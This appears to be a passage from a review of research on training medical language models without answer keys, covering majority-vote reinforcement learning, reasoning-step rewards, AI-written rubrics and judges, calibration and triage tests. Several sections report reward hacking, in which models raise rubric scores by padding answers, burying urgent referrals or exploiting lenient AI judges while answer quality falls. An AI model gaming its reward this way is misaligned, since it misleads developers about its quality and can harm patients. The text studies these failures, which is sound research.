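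Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, measured how quickly this agreement builds up. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the AIME 2024 problems, once with majority votes and once with the true answers. Agreement rose much faster with votes, and accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its limit. The model trained on votes finished at 22.1% accuracy, up from 7.5%, while the one trained on true answers reached 62.7%. The latter had trained on the answers to its own test, so its score is an upper limit rather than a fair target.

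Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Peek at the Answer* that, in the worst cases, models trained on majority votes could end up giving the same final answer to every problem in a batch. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked maths problems during training and found that more of them went from right to wrong than the model truly learned to solve. It also found that the damage was irreversible once the majority vote had settled on a wrong answer.

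Rewording a question may be a better way to check the answer than repeating it. In *Self-Harmony*, Wang, Huang and colleagues found that models' correct answers changed much less than their wrong answers when a question was reworded. A user could therefore ask about the same patient in different words, though heavy training on votes might make the wrong answer stable too.

### A bigger vote cannot correct a wrong favourite

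Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show when collecting more samples can fix a wrong vote. They separate cases where the model favours a wrong answer from cases where it favours the right one but produces an unlucky set of samples.

For a question with two possible answers, let *V* be the chance that a vote misses the model's real favourite. The vote is wrong with probability *V* if the favourite is right and 1 − *V* if the favourite is wrong. The team proves that

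*V* ≤ exp(−2*m*(*ρ* − ½)²)

where *m* is the number of samples and *ρ* is the probability that a single answer is right. *V* therefore shrinks quickly as *m* grows. More samples make the vote more reliable when the model favours the right answer, but they make a wrong vote more certain when it does not.

The same thing happens with the metformin question, even though it has four options. "Halve the maximum dose" would beat "stop metformin" by luck about 8% of the time with 64 samples, but less than 1% of the time with 256, so the bigger vote almost eliminates the occasional correct reward.

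A developer generally cannot tell from the votes alone whether the model's most common answer is right. Near-unanimous agreement means that another vote would probably have the same result, but the answer could still be wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that finding or correcting such errors generally requires outside supervision.

Their experiments also show that plain majority voting performs unevenly on the AMC problems, where models write their own answers, and on the maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam.

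| Model | AMC before | AMC after | MMLU-Pro maths before | MMLU-Pro maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22.0% | 33.6% | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 34.3% | 44.8% | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.1% | 52.7% | 72.4% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 46.8% | 53.7% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.5% | 29.9% | 43.5% | Collapsed |

All five models improved on the free-form AMC problems, but only two improved on the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro problems. This fits Fan and colleagues' explanation, but the comparison is less controlled than theirs because the sets also differ in size. The AMC set has 83 problems and the MMLU-Pro set has 1,351, and He and colleagues found that larger sets are more likely to cause a collapse. The two models that improved on both sets also started with the highest MMLU-Pro scores, as expected from sharpening.

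The team scored every model at the end of a fixed training run, not at the point where it was most accurate. This is realistic because a developer without labels cannot see when accuracy starts to fall. The team's own method makes smaller updates on questions where the vote is close, and it matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons. It reduces the effect of unlucky samples but does not help when the most common answer is wrong.

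### Why wrong votes often cancel out

There is good evidence that training without labels can work. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports gains of up to twelve points on competition maths and graduate-level science. The model learns in a single pass from those of its own solutions that agree, which takes about an hour of graphics-processor time, compared with six to ten hours for reinforcement learning. Ye, Zhang and colleagues prevented collapse by training only on the reasoning, not the words of the final answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 43.3% across nine tests, compared with 43.9% when trained with true answers.

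*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers the best explanation of why wrong votes often do little harm. A training step combines the updates from many questions, 256 in the paper's main experiment, into one change to the whole model. At typical batch sizes, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the other questions' updates account for the rest. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

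The harm from wrong votes therefore depends on whether their effects add up. If the errors push the model in unrelated directions, their total effect grows only with the square root of the number of questions, while the useful part of the update grows in direct proportion. With 100 times as many questions, the total error grows tenfold and the useful part a hundredfold. If the errors all push in a similar direction, their total effect grows as fast as the useful part, so a bigger batch does not reduce their share of the update.

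To test this, Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the update from each reward and the update from true answers, all computed on the same model responses. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative value means the reward pushes the model the wrong way. The estimates can slightly exceed 1.

| Source of rewards | Share of rewards that were wrong | Cosine |
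|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True rewards, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True rewards, some reversed by answer length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True rewards, more reversed by answer length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Reversing a fifth of the rewards at random left the direction intact, but reversing the same share using a rule based on length nearly destroyed it. Majority voting performed almost perfectly, partly because the model's mistakes on different maths problems had little in common.

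Although each update went in the right direction, majority voting did not produce as good a model as true answers did. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single answer on a standard maths test had risen by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 points with true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer over 64 attempts had risen by only 2.6 points with voting, compared with 9.9 points with true answers. Voting mostly taught the model to give its most common answer more reliably, as He and colleagues would predict. But it also corrected the majority answer on 13 of 66 hard problems that the original model's majority answer had got wrong. None of these problems was used in training, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

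These experiments used maths problems with free-form answers, and the researchers warn that voting should fail when answers share the same mistake, as with widespread misconceptions. The old creatinine rule is a mistake of this kind. A model that learned it would tend to vote "stop metformin" for many older women with reduced kidney function, and each wrong vote would push the model in much the same direction. Unrelated medical questions might behave more like the maths problems, but nobody has measured how far medical errors cancel out.

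### Rewarding the reasoning instead of the answer

Fan and colleagues' solution, called PROSE, keeps the training loop but replaces the vote with a separate 8-billion-parameter model called Med-PRM, which estimates the probability that each step of an answer's reasoning is correct. The answer's reward is the lowest of these probabilities, or zero if the software can't find a final answer.

Using the lowest score prevents a model from raising its score by adding obvious facts. Suppose an answer to the metformin question has three steps: the kidneys clear metformin (0.95), an eGFR of 38 is low (0.90), and the patient should therefore stay on 2,000 mg (0.20). The average score is 0.68. If the model adds five more obvious facts that score 0.95 each, the average rises to 0.85 even though the bad advice is unchanged, while the lowest score stays at 0.20.

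The team saw this kind of cheating when it used the average score as the reward for training a model. The reward rose almost to its maximum of 1, but accuracy on the five-option version of MedQA ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's. When the team used the lowest score instead, accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

PROSE raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score across the four sets of medical questions from 63.5% to 74.0%, while majority voting raised it to 67.1%. With PROSE, the model scored higher than every medical model of similar size in the comparison and close to GPT-4o-mini's 74.4%. Some of the improvement carried over to questions the model had not trained on. After training only on five-option MedQA, its score rose from 65.7% to 72.3% on DDXPlus, but only from 55.0% to 56.1% on MedMCQA. The smallest model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, gained less. It averaged 61.4% after PROSE,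 below the 63.3% it reached without any training when Med-PRM picked the best of 16 answers.

This is the strongest result so far for training a medical model without an answer key. It also fits a broader recommendation from He and colleagues, who expect more from rewards from outside the model than from rewards based on the model's agreement with itself. In another attempt, *CasePlay* (2026) has a model write its own training questions from published case reports, so each question is tied to a document about a real patient.

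PROSE still needs a way to tell which reasoning is right, and it uses Med-PRM for this. According to Fan and colleagues, Med-PRM checks reasoning against clinical guidelines and medical papers retrieved by software. Doctors wrote those documents, but a model decides whether each step agrees with them. Fan and colleagues do not report that clinicians checked Med-PRM's scores.

Exam accuracy rose even though PROSE's training did not use the exam answer keys, which is indirect evidence that most of the scores are sound. The exam results would not reveal a Med-PRM mistake that is also in the answer keys, such as the old creatinine rule. Med-PRM would also make that mistake on every similar patient, and Wilson and colleagues found that repeated errors of this kind do not cancel out.

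## AI-written checklists and AI judges in place of doctors

Exam questions have one right option, but a good doctor could answer most patients' questions in several ways. To train a model on patients' questions, developers often have an AI judge check each answer against a rubric, and a formula turns the judge's decisions into a reward. Doctors may write the rubric, edit one drafted by an AI model, or have no part in it.

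### How a checklist becomes a reward

Each criterion has a weight, *w*ᵢ, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets *s*ᵢ to 1 if the criterion describes the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. The most common formula, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), is a weighted sum:

reward = (sum of all *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ) / (sum of the positive *w*ᵢ)

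Any result below 0 counts as 0.

Suppose a rubric for the metformin question gives 8 points for halving the maximum dose, 4 for explaining that the kidneys clear the drug and 4 for suggesting another kidney test. It subtracts 8 for telling the patient to stay on 2,000 mg. An answer that explains the kidneys' role and suggests the test, but keeps her on the full dose, earns (4 + 4 − 8)/16 = 0. If the rubric omitted the penalty, the same answer would earn 0.5, and training would reinforce it whenever the model's other answers to the question earned less.

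Developers can automate every step of writing a checklist and grading answers with it. In *MedSonor* (2026), which describes a medical model that works with audio, one AI model writes the criteria after reading the conversation and a reference answer, another reviews them, and a judge built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model checks the medical model's answers against them.

### HealthBench and its AI judge

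The best-known medical rubrics are those in HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* puts the number of criteria at 48,562. Most apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" apply to many, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clearly enough. A model's score on a conversation is the points it earns divided by the positive points available, and its overall score is the average across conversations.

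OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers. To test it, OpenAI had doctors grade 29,511 cases, usually with two doctors to a case. Each case paired one answer with one consensus criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 grades and found that the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Little of this disagreement arose because some doctors graded more strictly than others. Differences between individual doctors accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades and differences between criteria for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Disagreement was highest on criteria about seeking more context (30.0%) and on emergency referrals (25.8%). The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, but genuine medical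 uncertainty made no difference. Doctors might therefore agree more often if the test cases included more information.

Raw agreement is a poor way to measure a judge because 77% of the doctors' grades were "met". A judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI instead used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Such a judge would have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

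GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample. The average doctor scored 0.65 against the other doctors. This is good evidence that a strong AI judge can apply these 34 criteria about as well as a doctor can. GPT-4.1's higher score does not mean it is a better clinician, because a grader that reliably gives the most common opinion will match individual doctors more often than they match one another.

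Other results are less reassuring. In a comparison described in *AI Consilium* (2026), even the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges assessed whether 50 answers expressed appropriate uncertainty, and all four were more lenient than the stricter clinician. In training, leniency is more dangerous than excessive strictness because it rewards a model for things it has not done. *MAM-AI* (2026), which presents a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, therefore checked candidate judges separately on the criteria that doctors had marked "not met".

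A small model can be a good judge. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared three judges with two groups of doctors on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical answers. The small Qwen3-8B had an average macro-F1 of 0.777, compared with 0.759 for GPT-5.1 and 0.826 for the team's own judge.

### What doctors' edits add to an AI's draft

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model gains when doctors correct its rubrics. The study started with 7,034 medical questions from collections in which users had compared two chatbot answers. Three doctors compared each pair again. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria from the question, both answers and the choice of the majority of the doctors. One doctor suggested corrections and a second had to approve the result. Three-quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round and the rest within three rounds, at a cost of about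 two dollars a question.

The three doctors chose the same answer for 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Researchers allow for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The doctors' kappa was 0.47, a little under halfway between the two. With observed agreement of 70.1%, this implies chance agreement of about 44%, since (0.701 − 0.436)/(1 − 0.436) = 0.47.

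The doctors matched the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time. A lay user's preference therefore predicts a doctor's choice less well than another doctor's preference does, but the difference is smaller than one might expect.

Lyu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on several versions of the rubrics, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. For one version, they worked with doctors to condense recurring criteria into 119 general principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. GPT-5.1 picked the principles that applied to each question and turned them into criteria, so no doctor had to edit the individual rubrics.

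| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| AI drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts edited by doctors | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Generated from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Generated from principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

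Training with unedited AI-drafted rubrics raised the score on HealthBench Hard, a set of especially difficult conversations, by 16.0 points, compared with 17.7 points for rubrics edited by doctors. The doctors' edits made a larger difference on the full HealthBench and on medical reasoning, adding about 4 and 7 points respectively. Lyu and colleagues write that the edits also made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the model trained with unedited drafts had the higher safety score.

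GPT-5.1 already had information on which answer most of the doctors preferred when it wrote the drafts, so the experiment does not show what happens when an AI writes a rubric with no clinical guidance.

The principles are the most useful result for a developer with few doctors. When trained on the same questions, the model did about as well on HealthBench with rubrics generated from the principles as with rubrics that doctors had edited one by one. Adding more questions then raised its scores further. A small group of doctors can approve the 119 principles and revise them when the guidance changes.

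### Replacing case-by-case criteria with general ones

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reduced the criteria for HealthBench's health-data conversations to 29 general ones. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and people refined the groups. Two experts from the lab checked about a tenth of the group assignments (500) and agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.9). During training, a language model selects the criteria that apply to each conversation, 11.5 on average.

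The team tested its models against HealthBench's original doctor-written criteria rather than its own 29 criteria. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 34.5% on held-out conversations after training with Health-SCORE, compared with 32.1% after training with criteria that GPT-4.1 had written for each case. Training with Health-SCORE gave results competitive with training on the doctors' own case-by-case criteria. The model trained with Health-SCORE also did best on CSEDB, a Chinese medical test that was not used to create the criteria, which makes it less likely that the model had simply learned what HealthBench rewards.

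General criteria rely more on the judge's own medical knowledge. One of the 29 criteria requires "appropriate alternative medication with appropriate dosage" when a patient's organs are not working normally. The woman on metformin is such a patient, but she should take a lower dose of the same drug. A judge that had learned the old creatinine rule could easily accept "stop metformin and switch to another drug". A criterion written for her case could specify 1,000 mg of metformin a day.

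Health-SCORE condenses criteria that doctors wrote, so it applies their work to more conversations but still depends on it. Yang and colleagues describe the method the same way, and warn that a model might learn to satisfy the checklist without improving its answers.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Reward hacking means raising a reward without improving what it was meant to measure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* looked for it by testing a model on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on medical questions from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics, with the usual weighted sum as the reward. The AI judge was Doubao-mini during training and DeepSeek-V4-Pro during testing.

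On HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble the rubrics used in training, the model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On the consensus criteria, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular user, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Doctors wrote both sets of criteria. Anyone looking only at the usual HealthBench score would have concluded that training had helped.

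After training, the model's answers were about four times as long as before. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,890 characters. Of the two consensus criteria that applied to this conversation, one required a referral with enough urgency that wasn't buried in a long reply. The other required the model to ask for missing details or explain what to do in the likely situations. DeepSeek judged that the answer met neither criterion.

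Under a made-up rubric for the same question, a model can score higher by leaving out the urgent advice. A fever in a baby under three months old needs urgent medical attention, so the rubric gives the most points for saying this.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly tells the parent to get urgent care if the baby is under three months old | 10 | Yes | No |
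| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends regular feeds | 5 | No | Yes |
| Recommends light clothing | 5 | No | Yes |
| Lists common causes of fever | 5 | No | Yes |
| **Reward from the weighted sum** | 35 | **0.57** | **0.71** |

The long answer loses ten points for the referral but gains fifteen for covering feeds, clothing and causes. A model can give that general advice for almost any feverish child, while the referral requires it to recognise that the baby's age changes the decision. The model therefore learns to earn the easier points first during training.

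The researchers confirmed this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Removing the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by 0.3. Rewording alone changed it by about 1 point.

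### Why grouping the criteria helps

Now suppose the first three criteria in the table form one group, worth 20 points, and the other three form another, worth 15. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The short answer still earns 20/35, or 0.57. The long one gets nothing for the first group and earns 15/35, or 0.43, so training would now favour the short answer.

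When the researchers grouped the original criteria without rewording them, the score on the consensus criteria recovered from 26.0 to 34.9. Their full method, ProRubric, has an AI model rewrite each group as a short description and add a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. This raised the consensus score to 36.8 and the score on the case-specific criteria to 35.0. After this training, the model answered the question about the baby in 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

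The score also improved, to 36.7, when the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single overall mark. Like grouping, this method stops the model from collecting points one criterion at a time. Changing the weights did not help (25.3). A tighter length limit made answers 42% shorter but did not help either (27.1), so the answers' length was more a symptom of the problem than its cause.

Even ProRubric scored far below the untrained model's 54.1. Points still add up across groups, so the model gains by adding material, and its answers were about three times as long as before training. The untrained model also had an advantage on this measure because its short, cautious answers avoided many faults, though they left out much of what the case-specific criteria required.

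The size of the fall is uncertain because an AI judge, DeepSeek, also graded the consensus criteria. Its macro-F1 against doctors is 0.62, slightly below the average doctor's 0.65. When GPT-5.6-luna graded the answers, the score fell from 33.7 to 14.4. With Doubao-lite, which is related to the training judge, it fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. The score fell with all three judges, so the direction is fairly certain. When DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna compared pairs of answers without a rubric, DeepSeek chose the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

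This experiment makes the ClinAlign and Health-SCORE results harder to interpret, because both teams relied heavily on the kind of HealthBench score that rose here while the answers got worse. ClinAlign's training usually stopped within 20 steps, which may have limited the damage, but in a repeat of the *Scoring Higher* experiment the consensus score had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50. Health-SCORE has better evidence on this point, since one of its criteria discourages long or redundant answers and its model's answers averaged 364 tokens, down from 683 before training.

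### When the judge is easy to fool

Some reward hacking exploits the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions twice, using the same rubrics but a different judge each time. In a preliminary test, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 82.9% of the criteria, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1%.

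Every 25 training steps, the team examined the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, all three panel members rejected 39% of these judgments at the start of training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The judge gave some answers points by mistake, and GRPO made similar answers more common, so the model could exploit the judge without understanding it.

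The judges' mistakes fell into three types, which were about equally common. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer had not said, or accepted a related statement in place of the right one. In the metformin case, a criterion might require the answer to advise halving the maximum dose and arranging another kidney test. A judge could give the point for the test alone, or accept "your doctor may adjust the dose" as advice to halve it. The strong judge made the same types of mistake, but about a seventh as often.

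The model's HealthBench score also fell when it was trained with the weak judge, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of its gain by step 450, even as the judge's scores kept rising. With the strong judge, the model kept its gain. A developer without a panel can get some warning from the model's probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped improving around when the panel's scores peaked.

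In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with an ordinary AI judge. They then repeated the training with a deliberate flaw in the reward, a bonus for one irrelevant habit, such as praising its own answer. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

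Doctors had written the criteria in both runs, so checking the criteria did not protect the model from a faulty judge. However, the bonus was large and deliberate, and its effect depended on which habit it rewarded. Bonuses for particular words and for blessings produced scores of 44.4 and 43.2, still slightly above the untrained model's, and the model never learned to exploit a bonus for a particular format. When the model did exploit a bonus, it started between steps 68 and 460. It tended to start sooner when the habit already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones.

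### Criteria, judge or scoring rule?

A better judge solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three leading models compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when given the rubric, but the answer from before training on 78.4% when not given it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.10 for relevance.

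Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics leave too much out. In the RubricHub sample they examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including specific content, and only 8.6% went to checking facts or penalising undesirable content. A rubric can list ten things an answer about a baby's fever should mention, but it can't list every false or distracting statement the answer might add. Doctors' criteria in HealthBench have a milder imbalance, with 76.1% of the weight rewarding content and 22.5% going to errors and undesirable content.

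*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum, and its experiments allow a rough comparison. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric: the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

| Training reward | Score on the consensus criteria |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with the added criterion | 34.2 |
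| ProRubric | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with the added criterion | 43.1 |
| Untrained model | 54.1 |

Adding the missing criterion recovered about 8 of the 28 points lost, changing the scoring method recovered about 11, and doing both recovered about 17. The two explanations therefore seem compatible, and neither accounts for the whole loss. The added criterion may look more effective than it is, because it covers much the same thing as the consensus criteria in the test.

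Some of the remaining loss probably comes from the judge. Before training, a model related to the training judge accepted the medical model's answer and DeepSeek rejected it on 27.5% of the consensus criteria that earn points. After training, they disagreed in this way on about 45%. Mahmoud and colleagues found that replacing a weak judge with a strong one roughly halved the decline in overall quality, so a weak judge can account for a large share of the loss.

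Mistakes in individual criteria seem to matter less in these experiments. *Scoring Higher* fine-tuned the same model on RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six according to its rubric. The model's consensus score rose from 54.1 to 66.3, but its MedQA score fell by 5.7 points. The automatically generated rubrics helped select useful examples, but caused harm when the model could keep searching for easy ways to score points. In ClinAlign, too, the doctors' corrections raised the HealthBench score by less than the drafts already had.

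A wrong criterion can still do serious harm in the case it covers. If a rubric wrongly gives eight points for stopping metformin at an eGFR of 38, even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly will reward that advice every time, and grouping the criteria will only make the points harder to earn without giving that advice. Doctors are best placed to catch this kind of mistake, but to catch the other kinds they would also have to read what the model writes after training.

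## Confident errors and inconsistent answers in use

A patient who asks a chatbot about her medicine cannot tell from one answer how often the model gets such questions right, or whether it would answer differently a minute later. Researchers assess this by measuring the model's calibration and consistency, which also give some clues about what went wrong in training.

### Measuring overconfidence

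Calibration is the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives its confidence as 90% on a hundred answers, about ninety of them are correct. To measure this, researchers sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

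Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 90% confident in five of its answers, but only three of those are right, so the gap for that group is 30 percentage points. It is 60% confident in the other five, and three of those are right too, so that gap is zero. The calibration error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 points. A model that gave 60% for all ten answers would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence scores wouldn't help a user tell which four were wrong.

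Recent models have been badly calibrated on hard questions. Wikipedia's article on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very difficult academic test, lists results that Scale AI published in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46.4% of the questions right with a calibration error of 51 points, GPT-5.4 Pro got 44.3% with an error of 38, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 36.2% with an error of 47. The calculation squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count more. The exam covers many subjects besides medicine, and its developers chose questions that earlier models had failed, so the models would probably be better calibrated on everyday health questions.

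Poor calibration seems to arise mostly after pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain that if a model systematically gave its confident statements too much or too little probability, pretraining could reduce its prediction error by rescaling those probabilities. They reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that its confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

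However, pretraining matches a model's probabilities to its training text, which may be wrong. If 45% of the relevant pages recommend stopping metformin for a patient like the woman in the running example, a model that had learned the text perfectly would give that advice 45% of the time, whatever the current guideline recommends.

### Measuring consistency

A consistent model gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. In *The Clinicians’ Guide to Large Language Models*, Roustan and Bastardot (2025) warn that the content of a reply can vary considerably even when the question is identical. They advise clinicians to generate answers several times before adopting a model.

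A simple measure of consistency is the chance that two answers to the same question match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. Before training on majority votes, the model in the earlier metformin example split its answers 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% among four options. Its chance of a match was 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.325, about one in three.

The answers vary because chatbots normally choose each word partly at random. If a developer turned off most of this randomness, the model would answer "stop metformin" nearly every time, even though it gives that answer a probability of only 45%. A consistent answer may therefore reflect a software setting rather than a high probability.

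Tests that reword questions should change only details that have no medical importance. Advice about metformin, for example, should stay the same if a patient mentions her job, but it should change if her eGFR is 28 instead of 38.

Researchers often score open-ended answers using worst-at-*k*, the average score of the worst answer in a random set of *k*. Suppose nine of a model's ten answers to a question score 0.9 and the other scores 0.2. The average is 0.83. A random pair has a 20% chance of including the bad answer, so worst-at-2 is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76, while worst-at-10 is 0.2. Even if each patient sees only one answer, many among millions will get the bad one.

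### What different patterns suggest about training

An answer can be right or wrong, and stable or unstable. The following table lists the training supervision most likely to produce each combination.

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Usually right** | Plenty of accurate sources and labels that agree | Mostly accurate sources, with some that are outdated or wrong |
| **Usually wrong** | The same error repeated many times, as with an old guideline or a faulty script | Few sources, or sources and labels that contradict each other |

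A wrong answer is most dangerous to a user when the model gives it consistently, because asking again seems to confirm it. Training a model on the answers it gives most often can also make it consistently give a wrong answer that it used to give only some of the time.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong. The model had probably learned what a birthday looks like without learning this one, so it guessed differently each time. If a false date had appeared on hundreds of web pages, the model would probably have given that date every time.

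These patterns can suggest a cause but not prove it. A search tool that always returns the same bad page will also produce the same wrong answer each time, even if the training data was flawless.

### Tests that ask more than once

Models' medical scores drop sharply when researchers count only the worst of several answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower, and that models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) had each model answer 60 medical cases ten times. Counting only the worst of the ten answers lowered the score by about a third for MedGPT, a specialist medical model, and by two-thirds for Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B.

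Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the worst of ten scores can't be higher than their average. An erratic grader would also lower the worst score even if all ten answers were equally good. Both results are for models from 2025, and companies have since released much better ones. OpenAI publishes HealthBench scores for its newest models, but these can depend on the test set-up. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised that model's HealthBench scores less than three weeks after publication because it had misconfigured the tests.

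Repeated tries can also show whether a model fails on the same questions each time. Suppose a model averages 95% on single tries but gets only 80% of the questions right on all ten tries. If it always failed on the same questions, both scores would be 95%. This model fails at least once on 20% of the questions, but because its average failure rate is 5%, it can fail every time on no more than 5% of them. Its answers to at least 15% of the questions must therefore switch between right and wrong.

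### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

The most widely reported medical test of 2026 examined triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health in January, when it was apparently running on GPT-5 mini. They wrote 60 case descriptions, two for each of 30 situations, one with findings such as vital signs and laboratory results and one without. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately.

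The team submitted each description in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included a remark playing down the symptoms. The medical facts did not change, so the study also tested consistency.

News reports focused on the finding that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. That figure is 33 of 64 answers about just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (dangerously acidic blood caused by a lack of insulin). The study also included four emergencies with more obvious symptoms.

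| Emergency | Findings included? | Answers with too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Yes | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | No | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Yes | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | No | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis or a torn aorta | Both versions | 0 of 128 |

By the study's answer key, most of the asthma answers were wrong, and they were fairly consistent. The answers for ketoacidosis with findings were usually right but varied more. ChatGPT Health also made consistent errors by being too cautious. For patients who could safely stay at home and whose descriptions contained no findings, 95% of its answers recommended seeing a doctor.

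The most striking inconsistency involved a patient with suicidal thoughts who had identified a method. A crisis message appeared in all 16 conversations that left out vital signs and laboratory results, but in none of the 16 that included them. Separate safety software may control that message, so the model's training may not be at fault.

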